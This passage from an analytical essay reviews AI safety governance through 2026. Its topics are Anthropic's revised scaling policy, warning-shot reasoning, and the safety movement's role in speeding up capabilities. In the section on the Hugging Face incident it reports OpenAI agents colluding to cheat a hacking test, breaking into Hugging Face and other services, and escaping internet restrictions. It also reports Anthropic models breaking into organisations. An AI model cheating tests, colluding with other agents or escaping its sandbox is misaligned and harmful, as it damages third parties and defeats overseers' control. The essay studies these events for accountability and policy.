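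The higher levels were also a problem because staff generally understood them to require protection against theft by government hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the thresholds within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection in place by then without pausing or coming close to it. If Anthropic admitted that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to stop or slow down while its rivals continued. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he could see the incentive getting worse.

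This is a serious defect, and neither METR nor Hubinger had warned about it. When a rule attaches severe consequences to an honest test result, the people who run the test have a reason to interpret it generously. A penalty for missing a safeguard would give them the same reason. In nuclear power and aviation, outside regulators reduce the problem by making the final decision themselves, but Anthropic made that decision about itself.

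Several critics accepted that the tests were ambiguous but did not accept this as an excuse. One commenter remembered people complaining early on that the criteria were too vague. Another knew of no one who had suggested better criteria at the time or foreseen exactly how these would fail, and asked for evidence that anyone had. A third objected to Anthropic's claim that the thresholds had failed to create agreement about the risks. This person wrote that AI was only now becoming dangerous enough for people to worry, and that Anthropic had not tried very hard to convince them. A public sacrifice might have worked, but no company had made one.

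### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

Karnofsky says that a substantial pause without regulation was never a core goal. His review would be unfair if he restated the goals after seeing the results, a suspicion that FLI's later account of its pause letter also raised. His claim can be checked against the documents from 2023.

| Aim | METR in 2023 | Karnofsky in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies build safeguards | Stated as a benefit | A goal, partly achieved |
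| Prepare for regulation | Stated as a benefit | A goal, achieved only in weak form |
| Build agreement about the risks | Hoped that optimists and pessimists would both support the policies | A goal, with some success |
| Halt when safeguards are missing | Part of the basic design, with an escape clause | Not a core goal unless regulation backs it |

Karnofsky's account mostly holds up. In 2023 he described a wide consensus for conditional pausing as a route to regulation, and his later work on the subject included the escape clause. METR moved in the same direction before any result was known. *ARC Evals*, a forum copy of the original post, calls the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing major risks. On 26 October 2023, after readers complained, METR edited the text to clarify that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want them to replace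 regulation.

Anthropic's own record is worse. Its first policy promised, in bold type, to stop scaling up its models or hold back their release whenever its safety procedures fell behind. The forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* welcomed these promises as "good commitments". Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so he could not steer towards the Sirens. They told him to hold Anthropic to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose private statements he found consistent.

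Hubinger now says he was only describing where the policy's lines were, and never claimed that Anthropic could not move them. Habryka answered that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, since he started pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. That shows the policy had some force, but the force came from the company's own procedures, and outsiders who had relied on the policy could only complain.

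Some people say they chose jobs because of the commitment. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. It is reasonable to want such accounts, and Habryka's dozen conversations only partly provide them because he named no speakers. Karnofsky also conceded that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally.

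In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz separated the decision to change the policy from the broken promise. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but argued that it had still harmed future trust between companies, and between companies and governments. Habryka, quoted in the same article, thought the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic was right to abandon it given its aims, but still wanted people to hold the company accountable. If breaking a promise has no consequences, other companies have less reason to keep theirs. Karnofsky answers that people should judge the changes on their merits, because companies that are afraid to revise their policies will promise very little.

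Both concerns are real. Version 3.0 may be a better policy than its predecessor and still make Anthropic's promises less believable. An evaluator who compares only the two texts will miss that loss of credibility.

### Who had seen it coming?

After Anthropic announced the change, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had faith in the policy. He said he had been "right to call it empty" and asked people to revise their views accordingly. A LessWrong user then asked where he had called it empty.

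The user had looked for a source and found none. Yudkowsky's institute had published papers arguing that tests could not prove AI safe, but a policy can be insufficient without being empty. In one post, Yudkowsky had called failing to test an AI continuously a less dignified way to die, and had asked whether any company besides Anthropic would do such testing. The user suspected a "retrodiction", a prediction made after the event.

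Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had made several such predictions at a gathering in 2024, in a conversation with Anthropic staff that more than 30 people heard. The user agreed that those people should update, and promised to update too if others confirmed Habryka's account. But witnesses would probably remember a two-year-old conversation slightly differently, and nobody could know how confident Yudkowsky had been. Loose predictions are also easy to match with whatever happens.

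Other critics left better evidence because they put their views in writing. By early 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had written that Anthropic was unlikely to pause until its safety measures sufficed for more powerful models, and thought that many employees hadn't considered this. The 2023 critique of the escape clause and Habryka's argument with Hubinger are also on record. The sceptics as a group therefore have a good record on whether Anthropic would keep its word. Yudkowsky may deserve credit too, but readers who were not at the gathering have little reason to give it to him.

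Readers also reassessed Hubinger's post. A reviewer at the start of 2025 found it mostly reasonable in retrospect but rejected the claim that voluntary policies are pauses done right, though they thought the claim might be roughly true of policies that international regulators enforce. Another commenter, who returned to the post after hearing Karnofsky on a podcast, thought Hubinger had blurred the difference between a rule and a promise. In this commenter's view, companies had delivered the promise but governments had mostly not delivered the rule. The commenter credited Hubinger with predicting that a surprising number of companies would sign up.

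### Weighing an insider's verdict

Karnofsky knows things that outsiders don't, such as which projects the policy displaced and how it felt to assess a model near a threshold. He also has strong incentives to judge the change favorably. He had argued for it for a year, he works for the company that benefits from it, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is one of the company's founders. One commenter was astonished that people had written such long replies without mentioning how much money he stands to gain when Anthropic goes public.

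An evaluator can trust some parts of his review more than others. He admits that he helped set goals for protecting model weights that he already thought unachievable if powerful AI came soon, because he hoped to "figure something out" later. This admission is probably true, because it makes him look bad and does little for his argument. His account of the pressure to find models safe embarrasses Anthropic, but it is also his best argument for version 3.0, so it needs more checking. His inside knowledge helps less with his prediction that a pause would only encourage competitors, because that is a judgement about politics, and it is the one from which Anthropic gains most.

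Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote METR's original post, also judges his own work, but against his interest. In *Have we already lost*, as part of a gloomier look at the community's plans, he concludes that the post's vision of companies stopping when they find danger probably won't work. The policies that followed Anthropic's were less strict or less specific. He thinks xAI had plausibly already violated its own policy by early 2026, and even Anthropic had loosened its rules. Chan and Karnofsky hardly disagree about the facts, but Chan judges the policies by whether companies would stop, while Karnofsky judges them by whether companies did more for safety than they otherwise would have.

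Williams and Freund, who have no such stake in the policy's reputation, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0. After a closer look, they thought that Anthropic had chosen the best of three options by openly dropping the commitment and promising more information. It could instead have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. They particularly liked the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it chose to proceed. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

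They worried less than others about losing the commitment to pause because they had never thought a pause likely. On that view, version 3.0 did less harm, but the 2023 policy also did less good. It is inconsistent to praise the 2023 policy for its power to stop a dangerous model and then excuse the removal of that power because it would never have stopped one. The policy still deserves credit for the work on jailbreaks and security, the example it set for other companies, and its influence on the laws.

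An evaluator has to weigh this against what the community might have done with the same people and money. Habryka estimates that about 60 percent of the community's talent and funding moved into plans built on tests and conditional commitments. He would have preferred a campaign to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and to limit the computing power companies could use for training. A member of METR's staff disputed how much other work this had displaced, saying that only two or three METR employees had worked full time on technical safety before joining. Another user replied that about half of METR's staff had been around the field for years and would probably have found other safety work.

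Karnofsky thinks the political record is even stronger evidence against Habryka's alternative, because if governments wouldn't require a pause once there was evidence of danger, they were unlikely to order one without it. Habryka answered that he had never expected much support by 2026, and that early campaigning was meant to make a later pause easier. Nothing that happened inside Anthropic will settle the disagreement, though one participant told Habryka that his view of the policies had "aged better than mine".

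### The policies after version 3.0

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* opens with recommendations for the whole industry and keeps the company's own promises separate. Williams and Freund feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering the same transparency. A different kind of test came in the second half of 2026, when one competitor's model reached its highest danger level.

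OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyberattack abilities. Reuters had reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. This resembles what METR described in 2023, with a threshold, a partial halt and a safeguard before release. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so OpenAI might have taken the same steps without the framework.

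In his February review, Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, but for weeks at most and after security failures involving their own models, so his prediction has held so far. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company. Pausing some of its riskier training for a few weeks probably doesn't meet that condition.

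Outside scrutiny may have advanced further than version 3.0 required. That version requires Anthropic to submit a Risk Report to an independent reviewer only if the model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report. Karnofsky defended this narrow requirement because a reviewer could make unfair public claims about confidential matters, which the company would struggle to answer. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic's commitment could answer Williams and Freund's complaint that the company was marking its own homework. But it is voluntary, like the old commitment to pause, and its value will depend on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval.

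## Accidents judged as warnings: the rogue agent incidents of 2026

In February 2026 Karnofsky said that Anthropic could hardly justify a pause without compelling evidence that the risk was high. Many people in the AI safety community had long expected an accident to provide such evidence. They use "warning shot" for a visible but limited accident that might prompt people to act before a worse one, and some think such an accident would do more good than harm.

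### How an accident can reduce harm

An accident can lower the total harm from AI if the damage is small, if people notice it and understand the cause, and if they then do something useful in time. Let p be the amount by which the accident raises the chance that they act, b the harm that their action prevents, and c the harm that the accident does, including any bad reactions to it. The accident is net positive when

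p × b > c

As an invented example, suppose a treaty would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and an accident raises the chance of the treaty from 30 to 40 percent. The accident then lowers the risk by 0.2 points (0.1 × 2). But if the accident also has a 10 percent chance of starting a race that adds 3 points, the possible race raises the risk by 0.3 points, and the accident does more harm than good.

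As with Altman's firing, c excludes dangers that the event only reveals, so an observer can become more worried about AI because of an accident and still think the accident helped.

The forum post *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the Soviet satellite Sputnik as a precedent. Americans already knew about Soviet science, but many took it seriously only after the launch, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its pre-launch size. The example shows that a shock can move institutions that had ignored forecasts. But a race followed Sputnik, which is the response that people worried about AI most want to avoid.

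### Soares's argument from the pandemic

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against relying on warning shots in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to treat the Covid pandemic as a practice run for AI. It killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Soares thought very few researchers wanted to do this work. He expected a ban on dangerous AI to be much harder, because AI companies have enormous sums at stake and the danger is more abstract.

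He had some sympathy for the counterargument that the community's advisers would be more senior by the time of a later accident. But he doubted that even senior advisers would have much influence, and he wanted a reason to expect them to succeed in 2041 when they had failed in 2021.

Several people disputed his reading of the pandemic. One had worked on policy in Britain during it and came away thinking influence was easy to get and too few people were trying. Another pointed out that governments had acted strongly after the 11 September 2001 attacks and before the Y2K computer bug. That person thought the response depends on factors such as how sudden the harm is, whether it could affect the decision-makers personally, and whether they already have a plan to adopt.

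A defender of Soares answered that ordinary successes are not enough, because AI would require at least one government to perform better than any government ever has. The main disagreement is whether a partial response would lower the risk somewhat. The successes are encouraging if it would, but almost irrelevant if only an unprecedented response would help.

Another commenter suggested that an accident might persuade the leading companies to slow down even if governments did nothing. Few people expected this. One participant's prediction market gave a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

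### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and began to cheat together. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find information to help them cheat. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July without major damage to its systems or customers, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible. This account follows *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

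Two earlier accidents at OpenAI could not have prompted outsiders to act before September, because the public did not know about them until then. In May and June, OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, and in May other OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems.

OpenAI had also missed a warning inside the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that forbidden internet access had occurred. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed. The forum writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, once wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". OpenAI's staff knew about the incidents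 for six weeks without concluding that they were a warning.

The main responses came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Under way before the attack? | Evidence that the attack caused it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September | OpenAI pauses some training | Partly | Strong for the summer pauses | No |
| 28 July | Employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Probably | Moderate | No |
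| From August | Inquiries by members of Congress and state attorneys general | Mostly not | Strong | Only formal demands for information |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | Largely | Weak | No |
| By 14 September | Trump rejects guardrails | Yes | None | No |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Partly | Moderate | No |
| October and November | Two federal bodies for "super intelligence" | Partly | Weak | Only on federal agencies |
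| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | No | Strong | Only if the state wins |

### What the companies did

Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had paused training after the attack. In August, according to Axios, the company announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. These pauses are the best evidence that the attack changed OpenAI's behaviour, because OpenAI linked them to the attack and because delay costs it money. Scott Alexander argued similarly in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that a company would be unlikely to invent an incident for publicity if it then had to stop training, though he promised to admit his mistake if OpenAI turned out to have needed the break anyway. OpenAI also cited the abilities of its coming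 model, Astra, as a separate reason for tightening its safeguards.

Despite the summer's measures, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer after reviewing 141,006 test runs and finding that its own models had broken into three organisations. The attack on Hugging Face very likely prompted the review, and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins nine days after OpenAI's admission.

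The employees' letter is harder to attribute to the attack. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" AI development. The letter later reached 1,386 signatures. Its full text, which Mowshowitz reproduced, does not mention the attack. The signatories said they were acting because companies might be close to automating AI research, and Anthropic linked its endorsement to research it had published in June. The organisers would have struggled to recruit chief scientists from rival companies in a week, so they had probably started before OpenAI's admission.

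The attack may still have increased the number of signatures. Fortune reported widespread alarm about it inside and outside the companies, and one OpenAI signatory wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources. But according to a count that Mowshowitz quoted, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, against 3 percent of OpenAI's. If shock at the attack had been the main motive, one might expect a larger share to have signed at OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out, although its employees may also have felt less free to sign.

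In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. 80,000 Hours lists the essay among the responses to the attack. But Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, and his company, Anthropic, had been making a similar case since June, so the attack was at most one of his reasons. Outside evaluators were the only one of his proposals that Anthropic promised to carry out on its own.

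### What governments did

The inquiries are the most clearly linked to the attack, because the officials named it. In August thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, and their leader, Greg Casar, later called the answers insufficient. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation in September. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI preserve its data, according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*. The two parties reacted in similar ways, which is a good sign if the incident is judged by how much it polarised them.

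*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry among those into the attack, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role. The attack may have widened the inquiry but cannot have started it.

Work on some bills in Congress had also begun before the attack. In July Alexander welcomed one proposal to require safety audits and incident reports, and another to require that companies be able to shut their models down. But in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* he warned that it might be too soon to credit the attack for the good news from Washington. The sponsors of the audit bill had been revising it for some time. In September Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders did cite the attack when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

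By July, the White House had recently begun to require safety tests, in practice if not in law, before companies released their most advanced models. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, pointed this out in Fortune but objected that the policy did not cover models that companies use only internally, such as the main model in the attack.

President Trump then rejected broader rules. By 14 September, Axios reported, he was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on internal controls, outside auditors and a supervising board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), but the companies took on no legal duty.

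The best evidence that the attack influenced the accord came later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December the companies are to hire an auditor and announce controls that stop models entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". That phrase describes what happened at Hugging Face, and the controls would at least partly answer Toner's objection if the companies apply them to internal models. The first review by a board committee is due by 31 January 2027.

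Other federal measures addressed different dangers. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead in AI. In November the Justice Department announced a task force on the same subject. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its purposes include preventing misuse by foreign states and criminals, and it took over the work of a group formed in January. Neither keeping America ahead nor preventing such misuse would have stopped an American company's own agents from escaping a test.

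California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) noted that the complaint mentions more than 80 cases in which OpenAI lost control of agents. If a court counted each of 80 cases as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000 in penalties, so the orders matter much more than the fines. No court has ruled, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

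### What safety writers concluded

Few safety writers have said whether the attack itself did more good than harm. Most of their optimism was about the employees' letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had estimated the odds of several possible futures, raised his odds of the better ones largely because of the letter. Alexander calculated that this increased the chance of human survival by a single-digit number of percentage points, and he agreed. Mowshowitz also became more hopeful, because of the letter's likely impact and because it showed how much support there already was.

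None of these figures measures the attack's net effect. They partly reflect support that existed before July and that the letter only revealed. The attack also gets credit for the letter's real impact only to the extent that it made the letter possible or more influential. If the letter cut the risk by 2 points but would have cut it by 1.5 points without the attack, the attack gets credit for half a point.

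According to Alexander, Soares thought the letter was too little, too late. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". 80,000 Hours thought the attack had still not received the attention it deserved.

By early December, Soares's low expectations of government had proved fairly accurate in Washington, where the main results were voluntary promises and unfinished inquiries. The companies had done more than his argument suggested, as one of his critics had guessed they might. The attack has probably done more good than harm so far, since the direct damage was small. That judgement depends mostly on company pauses that lasted weeks and on an accord whose first deadlines have not yet passed.

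### The costs of welcoming accidents

People can get used to accidents, especially when each one does little damage. In June, before the attack, Transformer had asked the same question about a model from Anthropic in *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* Digital Spirits counted many potential warning shots in the previous nine months that had changed little. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reported in November that even Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, still put the probability of an existential catastrophe close to zero. He may be right, since the attack shows that agents can escape a test but is little evidence about extinction. A lower estimate also suits his business.

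Alexander accused the economist Tyler Cowen of inferring from the limited damage that such attacks aren't so bad. He compared this to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The analogy works only if later AI attacks will be worse, which depends on how fast AI's abilities grow compared with defences. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned safety advocates against claiming too much, which he feared would make them look foolish. He suspected that OpenAI had not yet given some of the models any alignment training, in which case the attack would not show that such training fails.

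An accident can also draw attention to the wrong danger. Soon after the attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models. Nguyen and colleagues worry that talk of "rogue" agents hides the decisions of the managers who built and tested them. Bonta makes a similar complaint, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in an account that blames the agents. The company called the attack a warning shot "for us and for the world", presenting its own failure as a lesson for everyone.

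Valuing accidents also creates bad incentives. Someone who expects a small accident to save the world has a reason to neglect the work that would prevent it, or even to welcome one that hurts people. Attack Surface AI, a newsletter that wants policymakers to treat the attack as a clear warning shot, says that people should not hope for such events. People can still count an accident's benefits afterwards, as long as they don't subtract those benefits from the value of preventing the next one.

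Punishing OpenAI may also lead other companies to look less hard for incidents, unless the law requires them to report near misses, which SB 53 mostly does not. California's complaint relies partly on cases that OpenAI itself reported to the attorney general's office. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, thought OpenAI should get credit for testing models that refuse few requests and for not training them to hide suspicious reasoning, because both practices make dangerous behaviour easier to see.

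## Whether the safety movement itself has done more good than harm

People who feared advanced AI helped create OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face. To varying degrees, they also helped create DeepMind and Anthropic. If they brought dangerous AI closer, the harm could outweigh everything their letters, laws and company policies have achieved.

### Ngo's charge

In August 2026 Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, began publishing a series of retrospectives on the alignment community. By his account, the community planned to make faster progress on alignment than on capabilities (what AI systems can do). He thinks its members mostly pushed the world in the opposite direction, and that some gained a lot of power by doing so. He calls this pessimization, the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals.

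His history starts before OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund later backed the company. Altman and Musk responded to warnings about AGI by founding OpenAI, and Amodei later left it with other researchers to found Anthropic. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes how people inside these companies justified their work:

| Work | Safety reason | Result |
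|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3, at OpenAI | Researchers need a model strong enough to discuss human values | Much larger language models |
| WebGPT, at OpenAI | A model that can look things up will be more honest | The direct predecessor of ChatGPT |
| Gopher and Sparrow, at DeepMind | Language models are a safer route to AGI than agents trained by trial and error | DeepMind's first large language model and an early chatbot |
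| Anthropic's first assistant | Alignment research needs a capable general assistant to study | The predecessor of Claude |

The best evidence in this history concerns Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and seems to have brought DeepMind into the race by himself. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, in which Irving recalls that OpenAI's researchers had struggled to make language models follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". DeepMind's leaders paid little attention to language models until Irving arrived and told colleagues there that they needed to catch up. In 2020 he helped start Gopher.

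Other parts of Ngo's account are weaker. He doesn't remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, and assumes they thought somebody else would do it. He didn't check his account with most of the people he names before publishing it. He also withdrew one accusation against Amodei, about an OpenAI paper on how models improve with size, after seeing more evidence. The researchers also did not all agree, since Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the decision to scale up.

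Ngo says he can't reliably do the large-scale reasoning about consequences needed to judge whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, so he doesn't claim that it was. He is confident only that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their goals can't be trusted with great power, and that a community that doesn't hold them accountable can't be trusted either.

This makes the charge stronger than it sounds, because saying that people achieved the opposite of their goal requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. The community's goal was to advance alignment relative to capabilities, so Ngo has to show both that its members advanced capabilities and that they did less for alignment. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise highly capable AI, made this point in a reply. He accepted that he was following much the same policy as Christiano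 had, and said he should change it if it had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had simply assumed that there were almost no benefits. Ngo answered that measuring the benefits would mean evaluating counterfactuals that nobody can evaluate reliably.

### The overhang argument

People in the AI safety community often defended faster progress by appealing to overhang. The argument has four steps:

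1. AI progress depends on several inputs, such as computing power, money and better training methods.
2. If one input falls behind while the others grow, unused potential builds up.
3. When the missing input arrives, AI improves suddenly, and people have little time to notice problems or pass laws.
4. Advancing the missing input now uses up the potential early, so later progress is slower and safer.

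Christiano applied this reasoning to several inputs. He thought more investment in AI agents built on language models would significantly slow progress later. He also thought if researchers avoided making models more useful, people would underestimate AI and then rush to catch up. He would rather have the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field that spends little can increase its spending very quickly.

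The argument works if something other than the research determines when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that the supply of chips will allow dangerous AI in 20 years whatever anybody does. If researchers work steadily, AI improves at an even rate. If they hold back for 15 years, the same progress happens in the last five, four times as fast. Early work then makes progress steadier without bringing the date forward. But suppose early successes excite investors, who pay for more chips, and dangerous AI arrives in year 14. Progress is still steadier than in the five-year rush, but the world has six fewer years to prepare.

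Ngo thinks safety advocates chose whichever input to AI progress they wanted to speed up and assumed, often without saying so, that another input would hold progress back. He calls this the "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor is always whatever no advocate has decided to work on yet. Some advocates have worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and others are considering a European AI project. If people find reasons to advance every input, none will slow progress down.

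Chips were the most likely real limit, because factories take years to build. But Ngo points out that AI investment accounted for 39 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and much of that money goes to hardware. He remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the overhang, and concluded that Altman had lied about his motives.

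A second problem is that many safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI could soon improve itself rapidly through better software, without more chips. If so, the chip supply would not slow progress when it mattered most, and the people who sped up AI to prevent a chip overhang would have brought that moment closer. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but he thinks people can't consistently take it seriously and also accept the overhang argument. Marks, who disagreed with Ngo on much else, also found the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

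Some versions of the argument hold up. Barnett and others used it against FLI's proposed pause, and chips probably would have accumulated during a pause that covered only training. But the argument works only if the other inputs would keep growing at the same rate, and people who used it rarely tried to show that.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The most detailed dispute about a single piece of safety work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. Christiano, Irving and the alignment researcher Jan Leike saw RLHF as a step towards supervising AI whose work humans can't check for themselves, but according to Ngo, the next step more or less never came.

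In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He did not think RLHF research was automatically good, and he wanted people to stop treating progress on it as progress on alignment. But he thought RLHF had mattered little to AI companies' success. In his view, ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate examples of good conversations.

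Habryka disagreed in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it. His best guess was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

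Ngo sides with Habryka and cites a 2022 experiment. OpenAI's human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 model with about 135 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 175 billion to InstructGPT's 1.3 billion. This is strong evidence that the way OpenAI trained the model mattered a great deal to users.

The result is weaker evidence against Christiano, who was comparing RLHF with imitation. In the sentence Ngo quotes, OpenAI described the larger model only as GPT-3. Ngo added that OpenAI had also trained this model on example answers, citing a figure in the accompanying paper. If the raters were comparing InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, which had no such training, the result can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of imitation. Beth Barnes of METR also told Ngo that the result was probably inflated, because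 OpenAI had trained the small model to please the same raters.

Ngo's other evidence supports the same conclusion. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF, gave answers he calls fairly unhinged. Demis Hassabis, who had no reason to take sides between Christiano and Habryka, said of Sparrow that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Christiano probably underestimated the method's commercial value, though nobody knows how well ChatGPT would have done with imitation alone.

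Christiano's better defence is that he was replaceable. Another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning. According to the comment, he would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success and built ChatGPT or something equally good without earlier safety work. If so, Christiano's own contribution to the race was small.

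### When everybody is replaceable

Schulman was also sympathetic to safety and had co-written an early paper on it with Amodei and Christiano. Ngo argues that most of the people who might have built ChatGPT if OpenAI's team hadn't were also alignment researchers, and that they too told themselves somebody else would build it.

The formula for the OpenAI grant, (1 − r)E, where r is again the chance that somebody else would have done the same thing, can give the wrong answer for a movement when it is applied to each member separately. Suppose three safety-minded teams could each have built the first popular chatbot at about the same time. For each team r is about 1, so each concludes that its own effect is about zero, and the total is also about zero. But the chatbot would have arrived later if all three had refused. To judge the movement, an evaluator has to compare the real world with one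 in which none of its members did the work, so r becomes the chance that outsiders would have done it just as soon.

People outside the movement would probably have started the race to build ever larger models eventually. The journalist Karen Hao argues in her book *Empire of AI* that the race could only have come from OpenAI, but Ngo disagrees because computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. The movement's effect was therefore to change when the race began. A defender of the OpenAI grant guessed that OpenAI alone shifted the date by six months to three years, and nobody has produced a careful estimate for the whole movement.

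People who want a well-paid or prestigious job can nearly always imagine a counterfactual that justifies taking it. Ngo admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He compares arguments about doing good on the margin with an investor's promise to ride a stock-market bubble and sell before it bursts. Such a promise could be sound, but people easily fool themselves about it, and everyone who acts on it makes the bubble bigger. A commenter described a related trick as "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people take credit for their good effects but assume their bad ones would have happened anyway.

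Jan Kulveit, of a research group in Prague, replied that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. He said that in early 2023 his colleagues had identified several simple ways to make language models more capable, including letting them write out their thinking. They published none of this and went on with theoretical work. The group then struggled to keep staff and raise money, though its funding improved in 2026. Retrospectives can make this problem worse because they start from events, and a decision not to publish leaves no event to review.

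### A warning from 2017

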